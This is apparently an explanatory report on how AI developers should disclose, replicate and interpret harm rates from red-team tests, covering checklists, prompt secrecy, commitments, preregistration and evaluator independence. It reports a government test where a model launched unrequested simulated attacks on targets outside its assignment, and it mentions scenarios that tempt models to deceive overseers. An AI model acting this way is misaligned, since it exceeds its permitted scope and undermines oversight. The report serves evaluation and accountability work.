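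The Canadian guidance applies more directly to harm rates than STREAM does, because it addresses jailbreaking. It distinguishes a single trial from a user who asks for the same thing in hundreds of different ways, which is the difference between a one-attempt rate and an any-of-K rate. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the Wilson interval, described in the previous section, is 74% to 89%. But the guidance is general and has no scoring system, so two companies could both claim to have described their method while publishing very different amounts of detail.

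The third document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft by CAISI, which is part of NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 for comment until 31 March and intends its practices to be voluntary. The nine practices cover choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft says evaluators should consider publishing results for each test item as well as the total, and should qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

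The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in their own study of AI agents, think the final version should make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than a setting that evaluators adjust to save money. They also want evaluators to report how severe the failures were, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally in an average. The Box Commons, an advocacy group, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft is written for technical staff, although insurers and certifiers also use test results and may not understand confidence intervals.

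In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Canada, published *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The guidance excludes red teaming and refusal tests, but two of its recommendations are still useful for harm rates. Evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. For a harm rate, the sample of flagged and unflagged responses described earlier works better than a representative one, because 200 randomly chosen responses would include only about four harmful ones if the rate were 2%.

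All four documents are voluntary, and a later section covers legal duties. But a company that claims to follow a standard takes on a kind of obligation. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST explains that "shall" marks a requirement that a voluntary adopter must meet for its claim of conformity to be valid, not a government rule.

### A checklist for harm rates

The checklist below combines the parts of these standards that suit harm rates with the lessons of the earlier sections. An item is indispensable if, without it, a reader couldn't tell which of several very different results a percentage describes. An item is useful if it helps a reader check or trust a figure whose meaning is already clear.

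| Item | What to state | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Both counts (20 of 1,000), and whether the figure describes these responses, similar prompts or ordinary use | Indispensable | One flagged response out of 50 also gives 2% |
| 2. System configuration | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings, tools and active filters, and any difference from the released product | Indispensable | Fable 5.1 had harm rates of 5.33% and 0.47% in two configurations |
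| 3. Prompts | Number of distinct base prompts and templates, who wrote them and when, languages, selection rule, earlier use, and separate results for plain and adversarial prompts | Indispensable | The mix alone could move the invented rate from 0.5% to 15.5% |
| 4. Attempts | Responses per prompt, turns per conversation, and how many harmful responses make a prompt count as failed | Indispensable | A one-attempt rate of 2% is compatible with an any-of-50 rate of 2% or 64% |
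| 5. Harm criterion | The full written rule, with borderline examples | Indispensable | In an earlier example, counting useless instructions raised the rate from 2% to 5% |
| 6. Judge validation | The judge's version, prompt and cutoff, and how many flagged and unflagged verdicts people checked and overturned | Indispensable | A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses reports 2% for a model that never does harm |
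| 7. Uncertainty | A confidence interval and its method, and the spread across runs if there were several | Useful | Readers can calculate a basic interval from items 1, 3 and 4 |
| 8. All runs performed | The result of every run on this version, including discarded ones | Indispensable | If a model's true rate is 2% on every prompt, the lowest of five runs will typically show about 1.5% |
| 9. Exclusions | Prompts and responses that the testers removed, missing verdicts, and the reasons | Indispensable | Treating missing verdicts as harmless can turn 10% into 3% |
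| 10. Who ran and paid for the test | The testers, their funding, and who could block or edit the report | Useful | This doesn't change what the figure measures, but it affects how far to trust the other nine items |

Some people would call the seventh item, the interval, indispensable. ISED calls for intervals almost everywhere, and McCaslin and colleagues include them in their minimum. Any company that can calculate an interval should publish it. But an interval without the other items may do more harm than good, because "2%, with an interval of 1.3% to 3.1%" sounds rigorous even if nobody checked the judge.

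The tenth item is on ISED's minimum list and takes only a sentence or two, so a company has no good excuse for leaving it out. If a contractor ran the test, the company should state who controlled publication as well as who paid. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks before release, says it has published reports independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. A reader can reasonably give such a report more weight than a sentence the developer chose from a contractor's findings.

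Severity could be an eleventh item, as the Princeton comment suggests. Twenty tasteless jokes and 20 usable recipes for a nerve agent would produce the same 2% harm rate. A company that tests for several kinds of harm can show most of the difference in severity by publishing a count for each kind.

### The invented report, rewritten

Here is the invented company's sentence expanded into a report that satisfies the checklist. All the details are invented.

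> An automated judge flagged 20 of 1,000 responses from Model M as harmful (2.0%). After people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, the company estimates that 1.7% were harmful (95% interval for similar prompts: 1.0% to 4.1%). This estimate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The company tested the released version through the API at temperature 1, with no system prompt, tools or added filters. Staff and six outside specialists wrote the prompts in English in February, covering eight kinds of harm. No two prompts share a template, and nobody selected them for past failures or used them in training or tuning. The judge flagged 5 of 900 plain requests and 15 of 100 that used a fictional frame or a false claim of authority. Each prompt received one response, so the result doesn't cover users who try repeatedly. A response counted as harmful if it offered steps towards the requested harm, even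 steps that would fail. An appendix gives the full rule and the judge's version, prompt and cutoff. Two contractors, who did not see the judge's verdicts, read all 20 flagged responses and a random 200 of the other 980. They agreed on 211 of the 220 (kappa 0.67), and a third contractor decided the rest. The contractors' final verdicts confirmed 12 of the 20 flagged responses as harmful and identified one harmful response among the 200. This was the only run of these prompts on any version of the model. Staff removed 60 duplicate prompts before the run and resent four requests that timed out. Every response received a verdict. The company's safety team designed and ran the test, and the company paid for it, including the contractors.

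The interval is wider than the earlier 1.3% to 3.1% because it also allows for harmful responses the judge missed. With separate figures for plain and adversarial requests, a customer can calculate the flagged rate for their own expected mix. If they expect only 1% of harmful requests to be adversarial, the rate is about 0.7% (0.99 × 0.56% + 0.01 × 15%).

The report took little extra writing, since a company that had run the test properly would already know all of this. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they also found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

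### The case for secrecy

A company may have good reasons not to publish its prompts. ISED warns that publishing a jailbreak test in full would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Test sets on weapons or hacking can also contain dangerous information in their questions and model answers. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, compared the dispute over publication to the older debate in biology over whether to publish research that could help someone cause an epidemic.

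Published prompts also tend to end up in training data. Testers sometimes include a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove the file, but this works only if developers look for it. Publishing only part of the set may not be safe either, because, as ISED points out, a developer could use the released prompts to generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. ISED concludes that testers have to withhold a large proportion of the set to reduce the risk substantially, and that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

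The strength of these arguments depends on the material. A new attack that works on several companies' models is worth keeping private, at least until the companies have fixed the weakness. A criminal learns nothing from a plain request for bomb-making instructions, so the only reason to withhold it is to keep the test useful. Neither argument justifies hiding the number of prompts, attempts, runs or missing verdicts, or how often the judge was wrong. The rewritten report contains no prompts, attacks or harmful responses. The main exception is a judge that also works as a live safety filter, because attackers could use its prompt and cutoff to get past it. The company can keep those two details private and still publish the judge's errors.

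A company that keeps its red-team prompts secret can still tune its own model to them, which is one of the problems secrecy is meant to prevent. Its developers have the most to gain from doing so. Readers of a self-reported harm rate from a private test set have to trust that nobody did.

ISED recommends varying the detail by audience. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more under suitable controls, and the system's developer may need everything, including the weaknesses found. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how the public can know that the private details support the public claim.

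### Ways to disclose part of a test

The simplest remedy is to publish a few sample prompts. STREAM requires at least one example with a response, which may be heavily redacted. For full credit, the report must also say whether the example is typical. One of the standard's examples blacks out the pathogen and the method but still shows the kind of answer required. It also places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

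A company that chooses its own samples will choose good ones, so it would be better for an outsider to pick them at random. If 30% of the invented company's prompts were not really harmful requests, a random sample of 20 would include about six of them. If only 5% were flawed, the sample would have a 36% chance of including none. But the company can no longer treat the prompts it reveals as secret in future tests.

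Counts by category reveal less about the prompts and are often more useful to readers. A company can publish the number of prompts and failures for each kind of harm, language and type of attack. It can also publish one row per prompt, with an ID number in place of the text, the prompt's category and template, and the verdict on each response. This is the item-level reporting that the NIST draft recommends, except that the prompts are withheld. Readers could then calculate any-of-K rates for K up to the number of responses collected per prompt, allow for clustering, and see whether a few prompts caused most of the failures.

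A table of this kind can't show whether the prompts are any good. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the flaws in a set of jailbreak prompts only by rereading the text, because a table of counts for those prompts would have looked exemplary.

A third party could also hold the prompts. NIST announced such a programme in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme scores models on data that their developers can't access, starting with image and video models on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These aren't harm tests, but the same arrangement would work for harm tests.

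ISED suggests combining private prompts with public ones to detect contamination. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 prompts at random and publishes half. A year later, a new model gives 4 harmful responses to the published half and 16 to the private half. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance in about one in 85 tests, so the developer has probably trained on the published prompts or something like them. The tester should estimate the harm rate from the private half alone, which gives 3.2% instead of the 2% for all 1,000 prompts.

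Private prompts may not stay private. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the third party has to send the prompts there, and they may remain in the developer's logs. The third party can ask the developer not to keep them, or ask to run the model on its own machines, though the developer may refuse. The public also has to trust that the third party wrote good prompts.

A cryptographic commitment lets a company prove later that it did not change its prompts after seeing the results. Before the test, the company runs the file of prompts through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and publishes the string. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. If the company later shows the file to an auditor,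 the auditor can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published string.

The company can also hash each prompt separately and publish the 1,000 hashes as a numbered list. It should first add random characters to each prompt, since otherwise anyone who guessed a prompt could confirm the guess. After the test, an outsider picks 20 numbers at random, the company reveals those prompts with their random characters, and anyone can check them against the list. This makes sample prompts much more informative, because the company can no longer choose which ones to show.

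A commitment proves only that the prompts existed in that form on a certain date. The company may already have tuned the model to them, and the string doesn't show that it ran the test honestly. The company could also commit to ten sets of prompts and report only the best result. If the model's true failure rate is 2% on every set, the lowest of the ten results would typically be about 1.3%. The commitments therefore need to be in one public place where readers can count them.

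The last remedy is a confidential annex for a regulator or another independent body. STREAM allows a developer to omit sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. For the invented company, the annex could contain the prompts, all 1,000 responses and the contractors' labels.

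The value of such a statement depends on what the independent party did. Reading a random sample of prompts and responses is a much stronger check than confirming receipt of the annex, and repeating part of the test is stronger still. The statement should specify which of these the reviewers did and how long they had. Even a careful review by one small team could miss mistakes that outside researchers might have noticed if the dataset were public.

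### Registering the protocol in advance

To register a protocol, a tester writes down how it will run and analyse the test, then deposits this plan with a third party or in a public register before collecting any responses. A plan for a harm rate would cover the ten items of the checklist, with the planned runs and exclusion rules in place of the results.

The main benefit of registration is that it prevents the tester from choosing a method for its flattering result. If the invented company is considering three judges, two harm criteria and two cutoffs, it can calculate 12 harm rates from the same 1,000 responses. Each may be defensible, and the company may sincerely decide that the method with the lowest rate is best. With registration, it must choose before it knows which method gives the lowest rate. Registration also makes it harder to drop awkward prompts, discard a bad run, or keep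 adding prompts until the rate looks acceptable.

Registration can also settle in advance how a result will be interpreted. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which findings would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand. In their sample answer, an imaginary developer tells the British and American institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. People may disagree with the 40% threshold, but the developer can't quietly raise it to 50% after measuring 45%.

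A company can get around registration in several ways. It can try all 12 methods privately and then register the best, write a plan so vague that any of them would fit, register several plans and report on one, or abandon a test that goes badly. A public register with an expected reporting date helps with the last two, because outsiders can see which results never appeared. Trials run before registration are harder to detect, unless the prompts come from a third party and the company first sees them during the test.

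The biggest drawback of registering a test plan in advance is the time it takes. Developers publish model reports on tight commercial schedules, and a plan has to be specific enough to be worth registering. A plan may also commit testers to a mistake, since they often discover that a scoring rule is ambiguous only when they see real responses. The international network's guidance says that evaluators may need to refine their rules after seeing early results. The best solution is probably to refine them on a separate pilot set and then register the final version. If a problem still comes up during the test, the company can depart from the plan as long as it says so and also reports the rate under the original rule.

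If an outside tester publishes its full plan, the developer can prepare its model for the attacks described there, and others can use those attacks. The tester can avoid both problems by depositing the full plan privately and publishing only its hash.

Registration suits fixed tests better than open-ended searches, where testers choose each message after reading the last reply, so they can't list their prompts beforehand. These testers can still register how many people will take part, how long they will spend, when they will stop and what will count as a break. Registering that definition in advance would have made it unnecessary to argue afterwards over how many breaks Trajectory Labs had found in Fable 5.1.

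## Independent replication

Even with a complete report, readers have to trust that the company did what it describes. Independent replication, in which people the company does not control repeat all or part of the test, gives readers better grounds for that trust. But "replication" can mean anything from checking a sum to building a new test, so a company can truthfully say that outsiders confirmed its harm rate when they checked very little.

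### Four levels of replication

| Level | What the outside team needs | Must the model still be available? | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the rate from the logs | A row for every response in every run, with its verdict and any error message | No | Wrong counts, duplicate prompts, missing verdicts treated as harmless, runs left out of the report |
| Rescore the stored responses with another judge | The full text of requests and responses, and the harm criterion | No | A judge that misses harm or raises false alarms, a vague criterion |
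| Rerun the same prompts on the same system | The prompts and the exact system configuration | Yes | Undisclosed settings, an unusually lucky run, altered responses |
| Measure the same harm with new prompts | A definition of the harm and of what the attacker may do, subject experts, and time | Yes | Prompts that were too easy, not really harmful, or familiar to the model |

Recomputing a harm rate from the logs takes little work and reveals nothing dangerous, because ID numbers can replace the prompts. But it depends on complete logs that somebody has read. In its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) requires test builders to submit log files. It also asks them to run the test on a frontier model and check the logs by hand for connection errors and broken tools, which could be mistaken for refusals.

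Rescoring requires the text, which may include usable instructions for causing harm, so the team may have to read it on the company's computers. For a rerun, the company has to keep both the records and the whole system, including the system prompt and filters, which may change more often than the model. A reasonable rule would be to keep all of this for as long as the company quotes the figure.

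### How a wrong figure can survive a replication

Suppose the invented company's 2% hides three mistakes. Its judge catches only half of the harmful responses, though it never flags a harmless one. The test ran with a safety filter that customers don't get. And the developers had adjusted the system prompt until the model did well on these 1,000 prompts. An outside team works through the four levels, correcting each mistake as it finds it:

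- Recomputing from the log gives 20 harmful responses out of 1,000, or 2%.
- Rescoring the stored responses with a better judge gives 40, or 4%.
- Rerunning the prompts on the system that customers use, with the better judge, gives 80, or 8%.
- Testing that system with 1,000 new prompts gives 120, or 12%.

If the team had stopped after recomputing, its result would have matched the published figure exactly. Recounting the judge's verdicts in the log can't show that they are wrong. Rescoring can't reveal the filter's effect, because the filter had already changed the responses. A rerun uses the same prompts, so it can't show that the developers tuned the system to them.

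A replication can also repeat the original mistakes. If the team had rerun the prompts with the filter on and used the company's judge, it would have got about 2% again, and many readers would have taken this as strong confirmation. A replication report should therefore list what the team took from the company and what it supplied.

If the team skipped straight to new prompts, it would find 12% where the company had found 2%, but it wouldn't know why. The company could reply that the new prompts were harder, and the team would need the other checks to answer.

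### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also tested their own models for comparison.

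Each company used the other's public API, and each relaxed some of its own external safety filters so that the tests could run. The results therefore describe the models without some of the protection that users of ChatGPT or the Claude app would have had. The exercise comes closest to measuring similar harms with new prompts, and neither company was trying to reproduce a published harm rate.

Anthropic had a Claude model play the user, starting from 250 written scenarios. Another Claude model scored the conversations, about 1,000 with 32 turns and 250 with 80 turns. The scoring model didn't see which model it was scoring unless that model named itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the Claude models did, while o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4. Bowman and colleagues warn that "absolute values are not meaningful" in these scores because they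 depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios, but they think clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour.

Anthropic ran a second automated tester, which chose its own lines of attack, 50 times on each model. The OpenAI models again seemed somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. Its ranking therefore depended on the method, even within one company's report.

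OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each, or roughly 1,200 attempts. Its score covers only the most harmful tenth of the results, so it isn't a harm rate in the sense used here. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that errors by the automated judge explained most of the gap. The judge often mistook a tactful refusal for compliance, and did so more with the Claude models. By rechecking its results, OpenAI gave up a finding that favoured its own models, which makes its account more believable.

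Prompt selection favoured the Claude models in another test. OpenAI replayed conversations in which human red-teamers had tried to make particular OpenAI models break their standing instructions. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, because the attackers had not been looking for Claude's weaknesses. The same bias didn't always produce a visible difference. OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 simulated scenarios designed to tempt a model into deceiving its overseers. It had developed almost all of the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, but found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

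Making the configurations equal also made one test less like the way a business would actually use OpenAI's models. In a test of whether a maths tutor would stick to its instructions, OpenAI left out the "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that its models accept and Claude models don't. When it put the message back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often announcing an action and then stopping. Anthropic doesn't think these errors changed its misuse results much, but they make the more complicated scenarios hard to interpret.

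The exercise gave some support to OpenAI's internal finding that its reasoning models were relatively robust. It didn't confirm any percentage, and neither company claimed it had.

### A government test of GPT-6 Astra

Government institutes can replicate a developer's tests without competing with the developer or depending on it for income. UK AISI prioritizes the misuse of AI's chemical, biological and hacking abilities, AI's effects on society, and systems that act on their own.

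In September 2026, UK government testers reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which they had tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous hacking activity) turned off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

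Those percentages could come from as few as 48 runs of each model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even then, the Wilson intervals would not overlap, at 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided that the runs were independent and both models had the same configuration.

OpenAI's own statements, including the launch claim quoted earlier, sound more reassuring. On 9 September, however, OpenAI revised the alignment section of Astra's system card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI's result illustrates why the revision was needed.

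The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI says its assessment of Astra's hacking skills, which combined benchmarks with expert testing, measured what the model can do, while AISI measured how often the model attempted an attack without being asked. AISI's test also left out protections that Astra's customers have, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers would see such an attack. But missing classifiers can't explain why the model attempted the attack. Running AISI's scenarios on the released system with its classifiers on would show how much of the problem they remove.

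An evaluator can avoid some of this confusion by testing two configurations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a version close to the one OpenAI planned to launch and for a "railfree" variant, and identifies which version produced each result. SecureBio generally asks for a version without safety filters or safety training and one close to release.

### Access, time and publication

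Two organisations are trying to improve the terms on which outside evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation groups that Transluce, a research nonprofit, founded and chairs. The forum's standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI argues that AI companies shouldn't be the judges of their own work.

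In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines auditing as verifying a developer's safety claims and evaluating its systems and practices against standards. Verifying a harm rate would mean recomputing it, rescoring the responses and rerunning the tests, while evaluating the system might require new prompts. Brundage wants auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, get similar access. They would see what the company's highly privileged employees see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This would presumably include logs of unpublished runs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that testing through an API alone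 can't identify some serious risks, so access to model weights and infrastructure is particularly important. To check a harm rate, though, evaluators probably need the company's records more than its weights.

Evaluators also need the model to stay the same for long enough. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, about three weeks before the joint results came out, so the results covered models that OpenAI had already superseded. By then, Anthropic had also released a newer model and changed its system prompts.

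Researchers without a contract can test through a public API, but a provider's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, which many red-team tests involve. Those who test anyway could lose their accounts or face legal threats. The forum's letter asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, but only for embedded evaluators.

Evaluators who do have a contract often get little time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release, and that SecureBio received four. AEF-1 says at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

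Evaluators can easily rerun 1,000 prompts in four days, but they rarely have time to write new ones, have experts label the responses and investigate a surprising result. Evaluators with short windows are therefore more likely to repeat the developer's test, including any weaknesses in its prompts.

Developers may also ask to review a report before publication. The forum's letter allows a time-limited review for redactions, but only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but doesn't let them hide poor results. If it redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. This is especially useful because readers can't judge the importance of a passage they haven't seen.

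Staff may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive company information. Either way, the firings could discourage the candid conversations with staff that the forum's letter calls for.

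### Who pays and who counts as independent

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or future work has a reason to judge it leniently. The forum's letter says embedded evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings or have other significant business with the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR notes that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict.

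Refusing fees doesn't entirely remove the problem. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies, except that they give it access to their products and don't charge it for all the computing power it uses. It has acknowledged that this access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

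Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 allows too many conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist question. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. Adding a question about the past four years would largely close the gap in the standard.

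AEF-1 also bars financial control by the company under test, but it doesn't expressly bar control by that company's competitors. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in 2025 and OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Readers should know about this tie, but it isn't evidence of a biased result, because nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

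*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's twelve members more broadly, because many of them share funders and staff connections. This matters for replication because evaluators with the same backers and assumptions may repeat each other's mistakes. However, evaluators with no ties at all are hard to find. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths.

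One proposed remedy, published by Tech Policy Press, is for frontier AI companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies would still pay for their own scrutiny, but an evaluator could publish a damaging report about one of them without losing that company's fee. How well this worked would depend on who chose the evaluators.

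### The developers' reply

Developers accept that outsiders have a role. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, make methods more independent and supply missing expertise. It also says that these assessments should be secure, fit for purpose and used "where appropriate". Developers' reservations are about security, cost and competence.

The security argument is strongest for biology. In a separate brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) proposes dividing the details of biological tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that stay private. It recommends sharing details more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. A company might therefore restrict access to prompts, responses and model weights, and might want to check a draft for dangerous details, but this concern doesn't explain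 why it would withhold a table of verdicts with the text removed.

Recomputing a rate takes very little work, but the resources required for more demanding checks are an obstacle. Bowman and colleagues say that coordinated testing takes "substantial logistical investment", and they expect it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety evaluations. They suggest that releasing test materials openly would be easier to scale up. Keeping an old model available also ties up computers that could serve customers.

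Even skilled outsiders can set up an unfamiliar model badly, as Anthropic's trouble with OpenAI's tools shows. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists the information and skills that testing requires among the main challenges in deciding who should design tests, but it also lists the conflict of interest when companies assess their own models. Concern about competence is a good reason to vet evaluators, let the developer correct factual errors before publication, and give evaluators more time, since a rushed team will make more mistakes.

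None of these arguments explains why SecureBio got four days instead of five, or would justify a veto over unflattering findings. Commercial schedules and bargaining power are more likely reasons for such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations. Even without such a law, the invented company could start by sending a reviewer its 1,000 verdicts but not the text. This would carry almost no cost or risk, and the reviewer would need little more than a spreadsheet.

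## Weighing a harm rate whose methods are unpublished

Most people who read a harm rate can't check the logs or test the system themselves. They have only a percentage and a sentence or two of context, often from a press release, a sales document or a court case. They can still work out how much the percentage supports by identifying what information is missing and setting aside the claims that depend on it.

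### A procedure

1. Identify exactly what the testers tested, including the version and the safeguards in force. A headline may name a different product from the test report.
2. Sort the claim. It may be about existence (the system can cause this harm), frequency (it does so in 2% of cases), comparison (it does so less often than another system) or safety (the risk is acceptable). One sentence can make several of these claims.
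3. List what the source leaves out, using the ten-item checklist from the section on disclosure.
4. Bound the figure by calculating how far it would move under plausible values for the missing items.
5. Ask who gains from the figure and who chose to release it.
6. Write down the strongest claim that survives, and rely on nothing stronger.

Earlier sections give bounds for the invented company's 2%. The same model's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 15.5%, depending on the mix of plain and adversarial prompts ("Where the test prompts come from"). With realistic judge error rates, a reported 2% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to 3.8% ("Deciding which responses count as harmful and checking the judge"). Someone who tries each prompt 50 times could get a harmful response from as few as 2% of the prompts or as many as 64% ("Attempts, reruns and sample size").

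These should not be merged into one range, because they measure different things. A school choosing a homework assistant mostly needs the rate for plain requests, while a bank worried about criminals needs the rate after many attempts. The values should also come from published tests where possible, because with arbitrary values, any figure could stand for anything from 0% to 100%.

The table shows which claim is lost when an item is missing.

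| Missing item | Claim lost | What can still be said |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version or active safeguards | Anything about the product that people use | Some system of the company's gave this result |
| Both counts | Any margin of error | The company reports this percentage |
| Source and mix of the prompts | How often similar requests would cause harm, and which kind of harm is most common | How the system did on these prompts |
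| Attempts per prompt | Any comparison with another system, and what a persistent attacker could achieve | The testers recorded this share of failures, however they counted them |
| Harm criterion | How serious the failures were | The responses broke some rule |
| Judge's errors | At low rates, that the system did any harm at all | A judge flagged this share |
| Other runs and tests | That the result is typical | At least one test gave this result |
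| How often people make such requests | That the system is safe, or unsafe, in use | How the system behaves when someone does ask |

Every row of the table applies to "harmful in 2% of red-team tests". The most a reader can conclude is that the company says a test of one of its models flagged 2% of something as harmful. The reader can't even conclude that the model produced any harmful output, because every flag could be a false alarm. One published transcript of a harmful output would be enough to show that it did.

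### Choosing which result to publish

The row about other runs usually gets too little attention. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 2% and the company runs five tests of 200 prompts each. Each test will produce four harmful responses on average, but one may produce two and another seven. If the company publishes only the lowest of the five rates, the published figure will average about 0.9%. It will be 1% or less about three-quarters of the time, and zero about one time in 12.

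A critic who had the same five results and quoted only the highest would report 3.2% on average. Both sides would be quoting real results, but the average of all five tests would still be about 2%.

The more tests are run, the lower the lowest rate will be on average. It averages 0.65% across ten tests and about 0.4% across 20. Larger tests reduce this effect. With five tests of 1,000 prompts each, the lowest rate averages about 1.5%, so a reader who knows that a test was large can rule out luck as the main explanation for a very low rate.

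Choosing between methods is a more serious problem, because a larger test doesn't shrink the differences between their results. With more prompts, the test would only have measured the elevenfold gap between Claude Fable 5.1's two configurations more precisely.

A reported harm rate can be too low even when no one means to deceive. A team that measures 4% may look for faults in its judge, find one, correct it and get 2%. If the first result had been 1%, the team might never have checked the judge. Each correction may be right, but the team corrects the errors that make its model look bad more often than the ones that make it look good.

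### How far a good figure should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then the company publishes a low harm rate. How much this should change the reader's mind depends on how much more likely the company would be to publish that rate if the model were safe than if it were unsafe.

If the company can choose which result to publish, a safe model yields a publishable good figure 95% of the time and an unsafe one 60% of the time. The probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to

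0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.

If the company fixed its protocol beforehand and promised to publish whatever it found, a safe model still yields a good figure 95% of the time, but an unsafe one does so only 10% of the time. The probability rises to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%.

The published percentage could be the same in both cases, but it is much stronger evidence in the second because an unsafe model would rarely have produced it. Even a little freedom to choose among tests can make a pass much more likely. An unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing any one test has a 61% chance of passing at least one of nine independent tests (1 − 0.9⁹).

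The conclusion also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Someone who thought the model had only a 20% chance of being safe would raise that to 28% in the first case and to 70% in the second.

A company's silence can also be evidence that a model is unsafe. In the first case, 5% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones yield no good figure. If the company publishes nothing, the probability that the model is safe falls from 50% to 11%. The real drop should be smaller, because a company may be silent for other reasons, such as not having run the test. But when a company usually reports a figure for self-harm and then omits it for a new model, readers can reasonably ask why.

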